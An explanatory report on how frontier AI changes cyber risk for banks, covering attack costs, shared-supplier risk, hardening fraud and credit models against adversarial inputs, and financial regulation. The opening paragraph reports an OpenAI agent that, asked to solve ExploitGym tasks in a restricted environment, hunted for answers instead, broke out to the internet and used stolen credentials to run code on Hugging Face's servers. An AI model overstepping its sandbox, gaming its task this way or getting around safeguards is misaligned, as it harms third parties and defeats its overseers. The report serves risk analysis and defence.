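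One accident shows that these abilities can carry over to live systems. In July 2026, OpenAI instructed an agent to solve ExploitGym tasks inside a restricted test environment, with safeguards off. Instead of solving the tasks, the agent looked for their solutions. It exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to run code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Crisanto and colleagues point out that OpenAI had supplied a lot of computing power and relaxed the normal controls, so a criminal with a public chatbot would not have had the same means.

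### Faster versions of old attacks, or something new?

Adrian and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund argue that AI mainly lets attackers use existing techniques faster and on more targets. Recorded attacks fit this view. The NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine programs built for authorised security testing with cheap AI models. The attacks exploited only known weaknesses and were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

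Records of misuse also show AI helping with established methods. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that AI had been used for all 14 aims in the MITRE catalogue of intruders' methods. The share of users it classed as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of that year. The study covers only users Anthropic caught.

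AI could also make old encryption keys cheaper to break by known methods. RSA encryption relies on a large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages or forge signatures. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a test number 829 bits long. AI coding agents might lower the cost of factoring, for instance by adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

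Breaking a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 200 times as much work as breaking an 829-bit one, and a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one, by the usual estimate for the best public method. Security specialists have long considered 1,024-bit keys too short, and a bank that still has them in old equipment should replace them. In some older systems, an attacker who recorded encrypted traffic years ago could still read it after breaking the key.

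Those who see a step change cite models' test results. A week after describing the unremarkable attacks, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two positions are compatible because the unremarkable attacks are those that organisations have reported, while the step change concerns the most capable models. The attackers in those reports were mostly using cheaper models than the ones that solved Zero Energy.

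A known method of attack can become a new problem if it gets cheap enough, because criminals can then profit from targets that were not worth attacking before. Suppose an attack on a small bank has a one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding $1 million. Each attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so a criminal would lose money if it cost $5,000 and make money if it cost $168.

### Do costs favour attackers?

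Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million *tokens*, the units of text that AI companies charge for. At mid-2026 prices, that many tokens cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–$100 with cheap models such as DeepSeek.

These are prices per attempt. If an attacker matched the success rates on The Last Ones, each completed attack would cost about $8,000–$17,000 with Mythos Preview and $3,300–$6,700 with GPT-5.5. The $50 estimate is misleading because no cheap model had completed the range in the spring tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 on a harder network is better evidence that attacks are becoming cheap. However, AISI based that figure on an estimate of actual usage, while the BIS figures assume a fixed number of tokens.

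Attackers also have more known flaws to choose from. Software flaws receive a severity score of up to 10, and 9 or more counts as critical. Publishers listed about seven critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Banks therefore have roughly twice as many urgent repairs to consider as in 2022–25. The rise does not mean that software became twice as dangerous, because most of these flaws existed before anyone listed them. The latest figure also covers only seven weeks, and the totals grow with the amount of software and the number of people examining it.

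The BIS argues that costs favour attackers because a bank must protect every system all the time, whereas an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that attackers can find and use. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 63%. If AI triples the chance for each system to 0.3%, the overall chance rises to 95%.

By the same arithmetic, if the bank first uses AI to find and repair nine in ten of those flaws, the chance falls from 95% to 26%. A repair also protects everyone who installs it. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on many servers, patched over a thousand vulnerabilities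 in a single month. Defenders could gain an advantage over attackers if they remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, but Aldasoro and colleagues say it is too early to know whether the pace of repairs will last.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step in fixing it. Anthropic reported that over 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched at the time. Once a patch is released, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Frontier models can reportedly turn a flaw into a usable exploit in well under a day, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The ESRB is the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole.

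This leaves banks less time to test patches, and rushed patches can themselves cause damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike caused an outage that cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

A senior NCSC official expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The ESRB agrees but expects the advantage to pass to defenders in the long run. That shift will probably come much sooner for a browser that updates itself overnight than for a core banking system that few people understand and the bank can rarely switch off.

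### How one attack could reach many banks

Banks share operating systems, open-source code, cloud hosts and specialist suppliers. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of losing their payment systems on a given day. If the causes are independent, all ten will fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days. If half of each bank's risk comes from one shared supplier, this will happen about once in 200 days. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a bank couldn't detect the difference from its own record alone.

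An attack that stops one bank's payments can leave other banks short of money, even if their own systems still work. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B €500 million by noon, and Bank B plans to use that money to pay Bank C. If an attack stops Bank A from sending payments, Bank B has to borrow, use its reserves or pay late. A central bank can lend to Bank B, but only if the systems for making the loan and delivering the money still work.

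Customers can add to the damage from an attack by withdrawing their money. A bank lends out most of what its depositors give it, so even a healthy bank cannot repay everyone at once. People who lose access to their accounts for two days may move their money as soon as access returns, and customers of similar banks may do the same in case their bank is next.

The ESRB argues that the financial system has stayed stable partly because successful attacks were rare and seldom overlapped. If attacks become easier to carry out, they could become more frequent and overlap more often. There is good evidence that a single attack or failure can disrupt many firms at once, since attacks on suppliers and failures of settlement systems have already done so. There is much less evidence that such disruption would lead to a general loss of confidence, because most attacks on financial firms have stayed local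 and authorities have kept past disruptions from going that far.

Each bank acting alone also has too little reason to prevent a shared failure. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a bank that pays to find a flaw in common software gets only part of the benefit, so they recommend that banks and authorities coordinate the search.

### A hypothetical attack on European payments

The ESRB describes three invented scenarios and attaches no probability to any of them. In the most severe, a hostile state sets out to disrupt the EU's financial market infrastructure:

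1. The state obtains a working frontier model. Intelligence services learn of this but wrongly expect it to attack defence firms, power companies and waterworks.
2. With the model's help, the state finds vulnerabilities in European payment, clearing and settlement systems and gains hidden access to them. The operators notice some attempts and miss the more sophisticated ones.
3. The state fears that it can't hide its use of the model much longer, so it attacks early and hits several of these systems at the same time.
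4. It also spreads false reports to frighten the public.
5. It leaks the model to criminals and hacktivists, whose attacks on other firms add to the disruption.

The operators' backup arrangements cannot cope, and the EU's financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

This outcome depends on several failures happening together. One is that the operators have no coordinated way to share signs of an intrusion. Suppose the state enters five systems and each operator has an independent 30% chance of noticing. At least one will notice 83% of the time, and a prompt warning from that operator could lead the others to find the intruder. The scenario also assumes that European defenders have no comparable model. That was reasonable when the ESRB wrote, but whether it remains true depends on decisions by American companies and their government.

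### Could many models make the same mistake?

Shared errors in AI models could also affect many firms at once without anyone breaking in. If many trading programs read the same false story, they might all sell the same share. If several banks used similar fraud models, a criminal who found a way past one could use the same method on the others.

In some experiments, one attack fooled two fraud models or two forecasting systems, which gives some support to the idea that the same attack could work against several firms. But competing banks train their fraud models on different data, and many large banks build their own models. The risk is greater where firms rent the same model from one supplier.

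The scale of a shared trading error is also uncertain. Wang and Saxena's test agent put about $16,000 into a share after reading a false report. If 10,000 investors used identical agents, their orders would total about $160 million, which could greatly change a small company's share price but might barely affect that of one of the largest companies. Some agents would already own the share and behave differently. Traders who recognised the mistake could profit by trading against it, which would push the price back.

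The false Associated Press post of 2013 moved the whole market, but only for minutes. Adrian and colleagues mention market correlations and herding as possible dangers from AI but give no measurements of either. The evidence that similar models could cause a systemic failure is therefore limited to small laboratory tests and one short episode, whereas shared IT has repeatedly failed for many firms at once.

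The two routes would also call for different responses. When a cloud host fails, its customers' work stops until someone repairs the host. After a false story, an exchange can pause trading while people check the facts, but the trades already made will usually stand.

### Who gets the defensive tools?

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to find and repair flaws. JPMorgan was among the first partners. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including Swift, in over 15 countries, but some EU member states still had no participant.

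Ten days later, a US export control directive cut off much of this access. The government was concerned that users could get around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a new public model, and use it to find vulnerabilities. Crisanto and colleagues write that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for users who were not US citizens. According to the ESRB, Anthropic suspended access for all customers to be sure of complying. The government later let about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restriction on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the problem.

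A European bank that relied on the model thus lost it for 19 days. The restriction caused no known disaster, but it showed that a government decision can remove the same defensive tool from many banks on the same day. A bank can reduce this risk by arranging access to models from more than one country, or by keeping a model it can run on its own computers.

Defenders approved for a defensive programme do not always get full use of the model. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders two levels of access, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The higher level included GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95% of requests for advanced security work. The lower level provided GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its outer safeguards, but it still answered only 2% of such requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version.

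Attackers do not need approval once a comparable model is free to download. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model, released for download in November, with Anthropic's restricted model from June. The two performed about equally on three new cyber ranges, and neither completed the hardest one. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can recall it. In this case, restricting access gave defenders about a five-month lead, which helped only those who used it to repair their systems.

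Small banks and banks in poorer countries are likely to use that time least well. They run much of the same software as large banks but can less easily afford specialists and security tools. Even without access to a frontier model, they benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a common product. Nobody is likely to do the same for a program that a small local supplier wrote for three banks. Adrian and colleagues note that AI may be less effective against such custom software, but that its suppliers can be slow to issue patches.

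## How well can fraud and credit models be hardened?

A bank can train a fraud model to withstand some of the changes attackers make and can limit what those changes achieve. Hardening costs money even on days without an attack, because a hardened model often blocks more honest customers or misses more ordinary fraud.

### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters *θ* that give the smallest average error on past records. *Adversarial training* looks for the parameters that give the smallest average error after an attacker has altered each record in the most damaging way permitted:

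min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in Δ of *J*(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a record, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change to the record, Δ the set of permitted changes, *J* the error of the model *f*, and E the average over all records. In practice, a program attacks the current model, retrains it on the altered records and attacks again.

The result depends on Δ. If a bank hardens the toy fraud score against thieves who change the amount by up to 10%, the hardening covers a thief who sends €450 instead of €500, but not one who splits the €500 into two transfers. If Δ instead includes changes to the age of the account, which no thief can make, hardening causes the model to rely less on a useful signal. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposed defining Δ by what a change costs the attacker and what he gains from it.

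The credit experiment by Niewzwaag and colleagues shows how a badly chosen Δ can make a model look safer than it is. They trained a transformer on loans altered by a one-step gradient attack. Against the same attack, it reached an AUROC of 0.980, above the ordinary model's 0.905 on unaltered loans. The score was this high because the attack moved the fields by a fixed amount and the model had learned to recognise that shift, not because bad borrowers had become easier to spot. Against a cruder attack that pushed random fields to their extremes, the hardened model scored 0.858, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.864.

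Training on a mixture of attacks worked better. The resulting model flagged 76% of defaulters under the smallest-sufficient-change attack, compared with 51% for the ordinary model, and its AUROC on unaltered loans stayed at 0.903.

### Carrying an attack through to the features

Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, addressed a problem specific to payments. If a training program directly changes a computed feature, such as a card's total spending in the last hour, it may create a value that no payment could produce.

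In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) therefore altered the raw payment and recalculated the features. If a card's hourly total is €1,200 and the attack cuts the current payment from €100 to €50, the total becomes €1,150. The effect of changing a payment's time is harder to calculate, because different earlier payments then fall within the hour. Recalculating every such feature was too slow, so they trained other models to estimate the new values and dropped the features that these models estimated badly.

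They also gave each change a cost in points, based on interviews with fraud experts: 3 for disguising the internet connection, 4 for faking a location, up to 18 for changing the time, up to 26 for changing the amount, and 49 for using an entirely new card. An attack with a budget of 30 points could therefore alter the amount and the location but not replace the card.

The data included about 34 million online card payments from a real payment network, and 1.2% of them were fraudulent. The ordinary boosted-tree model caught 58% of frauds at a false-positive rate of 1%. The performance measure was the area under the curve of frauds caught against false-positive rate, counting only rates up to 1%, the range in which a bank would run the model. Moderate attacks lowered performance by about 30%, and the strongest made the model no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this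 damage but lowered performance by 4% to 7% when there was no attack.

The costs were illustrative, and the simulated attacker could see the model's exact scores, which a real thief cannot. Later benchmarks use public data, so other researchers can check them, but they mostly alter the model's inputs directly instead of altering a payment and computing the inputs from it.

### What the newer benchmarks found

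*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) compared more than 200 models and seven defences, all for neural networks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used three of its datasets and added decision trees and large pre-trained models. The attack combined gradients with the breeding method described earlier and kept every altered application consistent. On Lending Club data, boosted trees recognised 68% of bad loans before the attack and 10% under it. For a random forest, the share fell from 65% to 28%.

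The table shows how adversarial training changed the share of bad loans that five other models recognised.

| Model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, no attack | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 5.6% | 74.5% | 69.9% |
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| TabPFNv2 (pre-trained) | 59.7% | 9.0% | 60.4% | 41.2% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 16.7% | 13.4% |
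| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

The same hardening method greatly improved two networks and made two others much worse. (The paper's introduction gives 81.5% for the hardened STG, but the detailed results give 13.4%.) For TabPFNv2, the researchers altered the labelled examples that the model uses to make predictions and left its parameters unchanged. Its precision on unaltered loans hardly changed, so its resistance did not come from flagging many more people. TabTransformer and RLN may have gained resistance that way, because the paper does not report their false positives after hardening.

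In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues compared defences using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most frauds with few false alarms. The attacks could change only fields the attacker controls and had to produce valid records. Under these attacks, adversarial training raised a neural network's score from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on online card payments. Clipping extreme values before they reached the model did not help on loans and lowered the score on card payments to 0.367. A plausible reason is that a careful attacker does not need extreme values, while some honest customers have them.

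Adversarial training can also repair only part of the damage to a model. In Baviskar's experiment, calibration recovered but ranking mostly did not.

### Trees that expect an attack

Boosted trees have no useful gradient to train against. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) generated attacks on trees without one and added them to the training data as the model grew. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) changed how the training program selects the tests in a tree. Suppose a tree could test whether a payment exceeds €200, and thieves can shift amounts by €20. The program treats any payment between €180 and €220 as one that may end up on the wrong side, so it favors tests with few payments near the cutoff.

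*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) set how far an attacker could shift each field according to what the change would cost the attacker. On four benchmark datasets, an attacker had to move records 2.78 times as far to evade boosted trees trained for robustness as to evade ordinary ones. AUROC fell by an average of 0.03. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that, on cybersecurity data, training on attacked records helped boosted trees, but preparing a random forest for very large changes could weaken it against moderate ones.

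A program can sometimes prove that no permitted change to an input will evade a tree-based model. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) did this for models that detect network intrusions. It certified that boosted trees would still detect at least 99.3% of malicious traffic after any change within the larger of two permitted ranges. The proof does not cover changes outside that range or new kinds of fraud.

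### Models in which a worse input never helps

In a *monotone* model, making an input riskier can never lower the risk score. This prevents a flaw found in ordinary boosted-tree models, which may rate a €310 payment as safer than a €300 one because of a few odd examples in the training data. An attacker who finds such a flaw can take more money with less risk of being flagged.

Monotonicity works best when attackers can change a feature in only one direction. Malware authors can easily add harmless content to a file but cannot remove the harmful part. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), inserting content never helped a malicious file evade a monotone model. A thief can usually lower the amount of a payment as easily as raise it, so monotonicity does not stop him. The toy score is monotone, but the thief still got €500 past it by splitting the payment. A monotone credit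 model also gives a better score to an applicant who overstates her income.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) recommends building a robust model either by using only features that are hard to modify or by combining a monotone model with features that the attacker can only increase. In card fraud, the number of refused payments on a card this week is a feature of the second kind, because a thief cannot erase past refusals.

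These restrictions reduce accuracy. *More Is Never Less* (2026) cites earlier work in which monotone boosted trees detected about 13% less malware than ordinary ones. There is less evidence from finance. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Microfinance* (Paul, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) found that monotone ensembles and adversarially trained transformers were the most robust of eight credit models, but it is an undergraduate thesis that used partly synthetic data.

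### Limiting what an attack can achieve

A bank can also rely more on features that attackers can't control, such as the history of a shop's terminal. This made a large difference in the FRAUD-RLA and *FraudBench* experiments, but removing every field that a thief can change would also remove much of the information that identifies ordinary fraud. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) offers a compromise that keeps the easily changed features but caps how far they can lower a score. In the toy formula, the hour of the payment changes the score by at most 1.2 points, so any payment that scores above 1.2 at night is blocked at every other hour too.

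Limits on repeated attempts help only against an attacker who learns slowly. When Lunghi and colleagues let their program control every field, a limit of 300 attempts would have stopped it from learning to evade the random forest, but not the neural network.

Adding a second check works if the two checks fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss 20% of frauds miss only 4% together if their errors are independent. In *Foe for Fraud*, altered frauds evaded both models, which suggests that two models reading the same payment record are unlikely to make independent errors. Asking the customer to confirm the payment in their banking app adds evidence missing from the record, although a thief who controls the phone can defeat this check. If either check can stop a payment, adding the second also increases false positives.

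### When hardening costs more than it saves

Suppose a bank handles one million payments a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. As in the earlier examples, a fraud costs it €400 and blocking an honest payment costs €20. Hardening the model raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The bank now blocks 6,993 honest payments a day instead of 4,995. The extra 1,998 cost €39,960, so the hardened model has to stop about 100 more frauds a day to break even. That is about half of the 200 frauds a day that the ordinary model misses when fraudsters don't adapt to it.

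Whether the bank gains from hardening depends on how many fraudsters adapt. Suppose hardening raises the model's catch rate from 50% to 75% for adapted frauds but lowers it from 80% to 78% for ordinary ones.

| Share of frauds adapted to the model | Extra frauds stopped per day | Fraud losses avoided | Net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | −€8,000 | −€47,960 |
| 10% | 7 | €2,800 | −€37,160 |
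| 50% | 115 | €46,000 | +€6,040 |
| 80% | 196 | €78,400 | +€38,440 |

Hardening pays for itself only if more than about 44% of frauds are adapted to the model. Few banks could assume a share that high, because there is little evidence that card thieves adapt to models. If the average loss per fraud is €2,000, the break-even share falls to 15%.

Error rates that look small in other fields can be too expensive here. The robust PDF classifiers of 2019 raised false positives by up to 0.6 percentage points for two kinds of attack. At this bank, a 0.6-point increase would block almost 6,000 more legitimate payments and cost about €120,000 each day.

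The bank can save money by hardening the model only for the kinds of payment where fraud is concentrated. If 100,000 of the million payments are online purchases at unfamiliar shops and account for 500 of the frauds, the same rise in the false positive rate there costs €3,980 a day, which stopping ten more frauds would cover. The bank could also train a hardened model in advance and switch to it when adapted fraud appears, although it may take weeks for customers' complaints to reveal the fraud.

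### How to test a hardened model

A fair test lets the attacker adapt to the defence. Djilani and colleagues hardened TabPFNv2 against a gradient attack, after which it recognised 42% of bad loans under that attack but only 15% under the stronger combined attack. Testing with attacks prepared on another model can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the intrusion study, one neural network detected only 7% to 32% of malicious traffic under direct attack, depending on the training run, but at least 76% under attacks transferred from a surrogate model. A bank should therefore rerun the attack on the hardened model itself, and again after each retraining.

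A robustness test also needs to hold the attacker to realistic constraints. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested a boosted-tree intrusion detector with attacks designed for images. Two of them made every malicious record look harmless, but the records were impossible, with values as high as 247,739 in fields that can hold only 0 or 1. The paper's scoring tool, which discounts invalid records, gave the detector a worst-case score of 73 out of 100. Attacks that produced valid records lowered the score to 13. A tester who used only the image attacks could have concluded that the detector was robust.

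Finally, the tester should compare models at the same false-positive rate, as Melo and colleagues did, because a model that blocks every payment catches every attack. In the 2025 benchmark, TabNet recognised none of the bad loans after hardening, but it recognised 98% of the positive cases in a hospital dataset, up from 80%. It may have given almost everyone in each dataset the same answer. The tester should adjust each model's decision threshold until it flags, say, 0.5% of honest payments, and then measure how many altered frauds it catches. The honest payments should come from a later period than the training data, because customers' habits change and a threshold that flagged 0.5% in spring may flag more by autumn.

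Published studies seldom meet all these conditions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 of them and found that they consistently measured whether attacks worked, but less consistently assessed whether the altered records were feasible and whether the attacks accounted for defences.

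## What do laws and supervisors require of financial firms?

Laws on *operational resilience*, a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption, require banks to protect their computers against intruders, test that protection and report serious failures. Banks have far fewer duties to make their models hard to deceive. Those duties come from supervisors' guidance and the EU's AI Act, and they are weakest for fraud detection.

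### Keeping the IT running

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a firm must record every information and communication technology (ICT) incident, look for its root cause, and classify it by criteria such as the number of customers affected, duration, lost data and cost.

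The firm must report a *major* incident to its supervisor. Under DORA's detailed rules, it sends a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final one, with the cause and the actual losses, within another month. The supervisor shares the details with other EU authorities, which warn their counterparts in any other country that may be affected. Reporting a serious threat that has not caused an incident is voluntary.

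Supervisors also select some firms, mostly large ones, to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, normally at least every three years. In these tests, specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into the live systems behind the firm's critical services.

DORA also applies to critical technology suppliers such as cloud platforms, according to the European Parliament's *Digital finance*. In November 2025, the EU's financial authorities named 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, a national supervisor can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. Each bank keeps a register of its suppliers. The ESRB warns that these registers may miss dependencies further down the chain, such as open-source components, and that some firms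 are exempt.

British firms must identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the most disruption the service could undergo before customers or markets suffer intolerable harm. Since March 2025, firms have had to stay within these limits even in severe but plausible disruptions. The Bank of England runs its own tests that simulate attacks, and the Treasury can place critical suppliers under direct supervision.

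The United States has no single equivalent of DORA. A 2021 federal rule gives banks 36 hours to notify their regulator once they determine that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their business or is likely to. New York's own cybersecurity regulation sets a 72-hour limit for notification.

All these rules clearly cover stolen logins, copied model files and intruders who change training labels. They were not written with evasion attacks in mind, since such an attack leaves the bank's systems running and involves no unauthorized access.

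### Guidance on model risk

In April 2026, American regulators replaced their guidance on model risk for the first time in 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, including most fraud and credit models. Under the guidance, banks should check a model's design before using it, compare its predictions with what later happens, and have independent experts challenge it.

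A bank could attack its own fraud model as part of that challenge, but the guidance does not ask for this. Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes measures how well it detects past fraud, but not how well it would detect a thief who adapts to the model. The guidance is also unenforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

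The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The same announcement withdrew older guidance on credit scoring and on models that look for money laundering, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. That request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). An article in American Banker complains that bankers have to work out the risks of agents themselves.

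British guidance covers a wider range of models but a narrower range of banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, says in its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) that its principles apply to all types of model, including AI. According to the PRA's *PS6/23*, the principles are aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller banks. Banks with this permission must make a named senior manager responsible for how they control model risk.

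The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025. Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, reported in a 2026 letter to the finance minister that most participants in the Bank's own AI discussions saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. This helps show what firms want, but because firms rarely ask for more regulation, it is weak evidence that existing guidance is enough.

### What the AI Act says about manipulated inputs

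The EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules that names attacks on models. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this must include measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act does not set a maximum attack success rate, so a provider must judge how much resistance suits the risk.

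Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

| System | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a person | Yes |
| Credit score for a company | No |
| Card-fraud model | No |
| Face match that only confirms a customer's identity | No |
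| Trading model | No |

Some systems are hard to classify. A fraud score that a lender uses to turn down loan applicants affects them in the same way as a credit score. It is also unclear whether Article 15 covers Carla, the borrower who overstated her income. She is entitled to fill in the form, so she may not be an "unauthorised third party", even though her application fits the usual description of an adversarial example.

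The exception for fraud detection fits the Act's purpose. Lawmakers wanted to protect people from unfair or unreliable decisions, and someone refused a loan by a faulty model may be unable to prove that the model was wrong. A bank has its own reason to improve its fraud model, though the model's mistakes also harm honest customers.

The duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. A credit model already in service by then will have to comply only once its design changes significantly, and routine retraining may not count as a significant change. A lender could therefore keep using an old model that it has never tested against manipulated applications.

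### How supervisors responded to frontier AI

Most supervisory work on AI attacks in 2026 concerned break-ins. Crisanto and colleagues at the BIS's Financial Stability Institute compared responses in 11 jurisdictions, counting Germany and Spain separately from the EU. Authorities were mostly telling firms to carry out existing security rules faster rather than writing new ones for AI.

| Jurisdiction | Response |
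|---|---|
| Australia | Held meetings with firms and published a checklist for boards |
| EU | The ECB told banks to look for even minor flaws with the AI tools they already have, and to plan for more severe disruptions |
| Germany | The supervisor, BaFin, set up a unit for short, targeted IT inspections |
| Hong Kong | Told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed, and began work on a new test of recovery |
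| Singapore | Formed a taskforce with the banking association to share defensive methods |
| United States | A presidential order created a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the discovery and patching of flaws |

In Britain, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement in May. They judged that frontier models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They therefore expect firms to be able to fix many flaws at once, to plan for old systems that no longer receive patches, and to consider whether they have suitable insurance. A footnote adds that none of these expectations is new.

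The FCA then asked firms how they were using such models, and published the answers in September. Finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. Even after experts discarded many of a model's findings, enough real flaws remained to strain the people who fix and test software. The models also combined several minor flaws into a serious route of attack, so some firms had stopped ranking flaws by their individual severity scores and instead asked which important service an attacker could reach.

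New York's Department of Financial Services sent firms two letters on 21 May. It told them to reconsider how quickly they fix flaws, map the suppliers they depend on, and check code written by AI before using it, with human oversight if needed. These letters did not create legal duties either, but Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters on Responding to a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat* (2026) predicts that the department will draw on them when it inspects firms and enforces its rules. Linklaters, another law firm, makes the same point about the British and EU publications. A bank that ignored this advice and then suffered a break-in would have trouble arguing that its security was adequate.

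At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. He asked governments to support the safe release of frontier models, according to the FSB (2026), and called on financial firms to make sure they can recover from attacks. Seers, of Reuters, reports that he also warned that many countries have no system for managing how companies deploy advanced models. Financial supervisors can do little about that, because most of their powers cover the firms that use the models, not the companies that build them.

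*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that by October, American and European regulators were also examining how banks control AI agents. Crisanto and colleagues recommend that a bank list its agents, log what they do, limit their access to tools and data, require human approval for high-impact actions and keep a reliable way to stop them. These controls would also limit what an agent can do after a prompt injection. However, the recommendations are advice to supervisors and firms and are not binding.

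### Patch at once, or test first?

Supervisors want banks to install patches faster but also to change important systems carefully. DORA requires a bank to have a policy for patches and to test, approve and record changes to its systems.

Those who favour speed note that attackers can now quickly turn a released patch into an exploit. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the supplier up to 90 days to fix it before they publish, but this delay protects users only until the patch is released. The ESRB describes periods in which an exploit would exist before any bank could test and install the patch. Crisanto and colleagues cite guidance in which a British industry group expects the time allowed for repairs to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. They also cite an industry paper arguing that supervisors should accept more planned downtime as a sign of good security.

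One reason for caution in patching is that a faulty update can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Rushing many patches also makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem. New York's regulator also has a newer concern, that an AI tool repairing code may make changes nobody knows about or destroy code the firm needs.

The right delay depends on the likelihood of an attack. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs €10 million, and testing removes that risk. Skipping the tests then costs €200,000 on average. If the unpatched flaw has a 0.01% chance per day of letting in an intruder who causes €50 million of damage, each day of waiting costs €5,000, so up to 40 days of testing are worthwhile. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.2%, each day costs €100,000, and the bank should wait no more than two. (All these figures are invented.)

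A bank can therefore justify a slow procedure for an isolated ledger and a very fast one for a server facing the internet. It can also shorten its exposure without skipping tests, for example by disconnecting the affected system, blocking the vulnerable function, or installing the patch on a few machines first. DORA's detailed rules allow a bank to make emergency changes and review and approve them afterwards. The FCA's findings suggest that a shortage of people and equipment to test so many patches is a bigger obstacle than the rules.

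### If thieves evade a fraud model for six weeks

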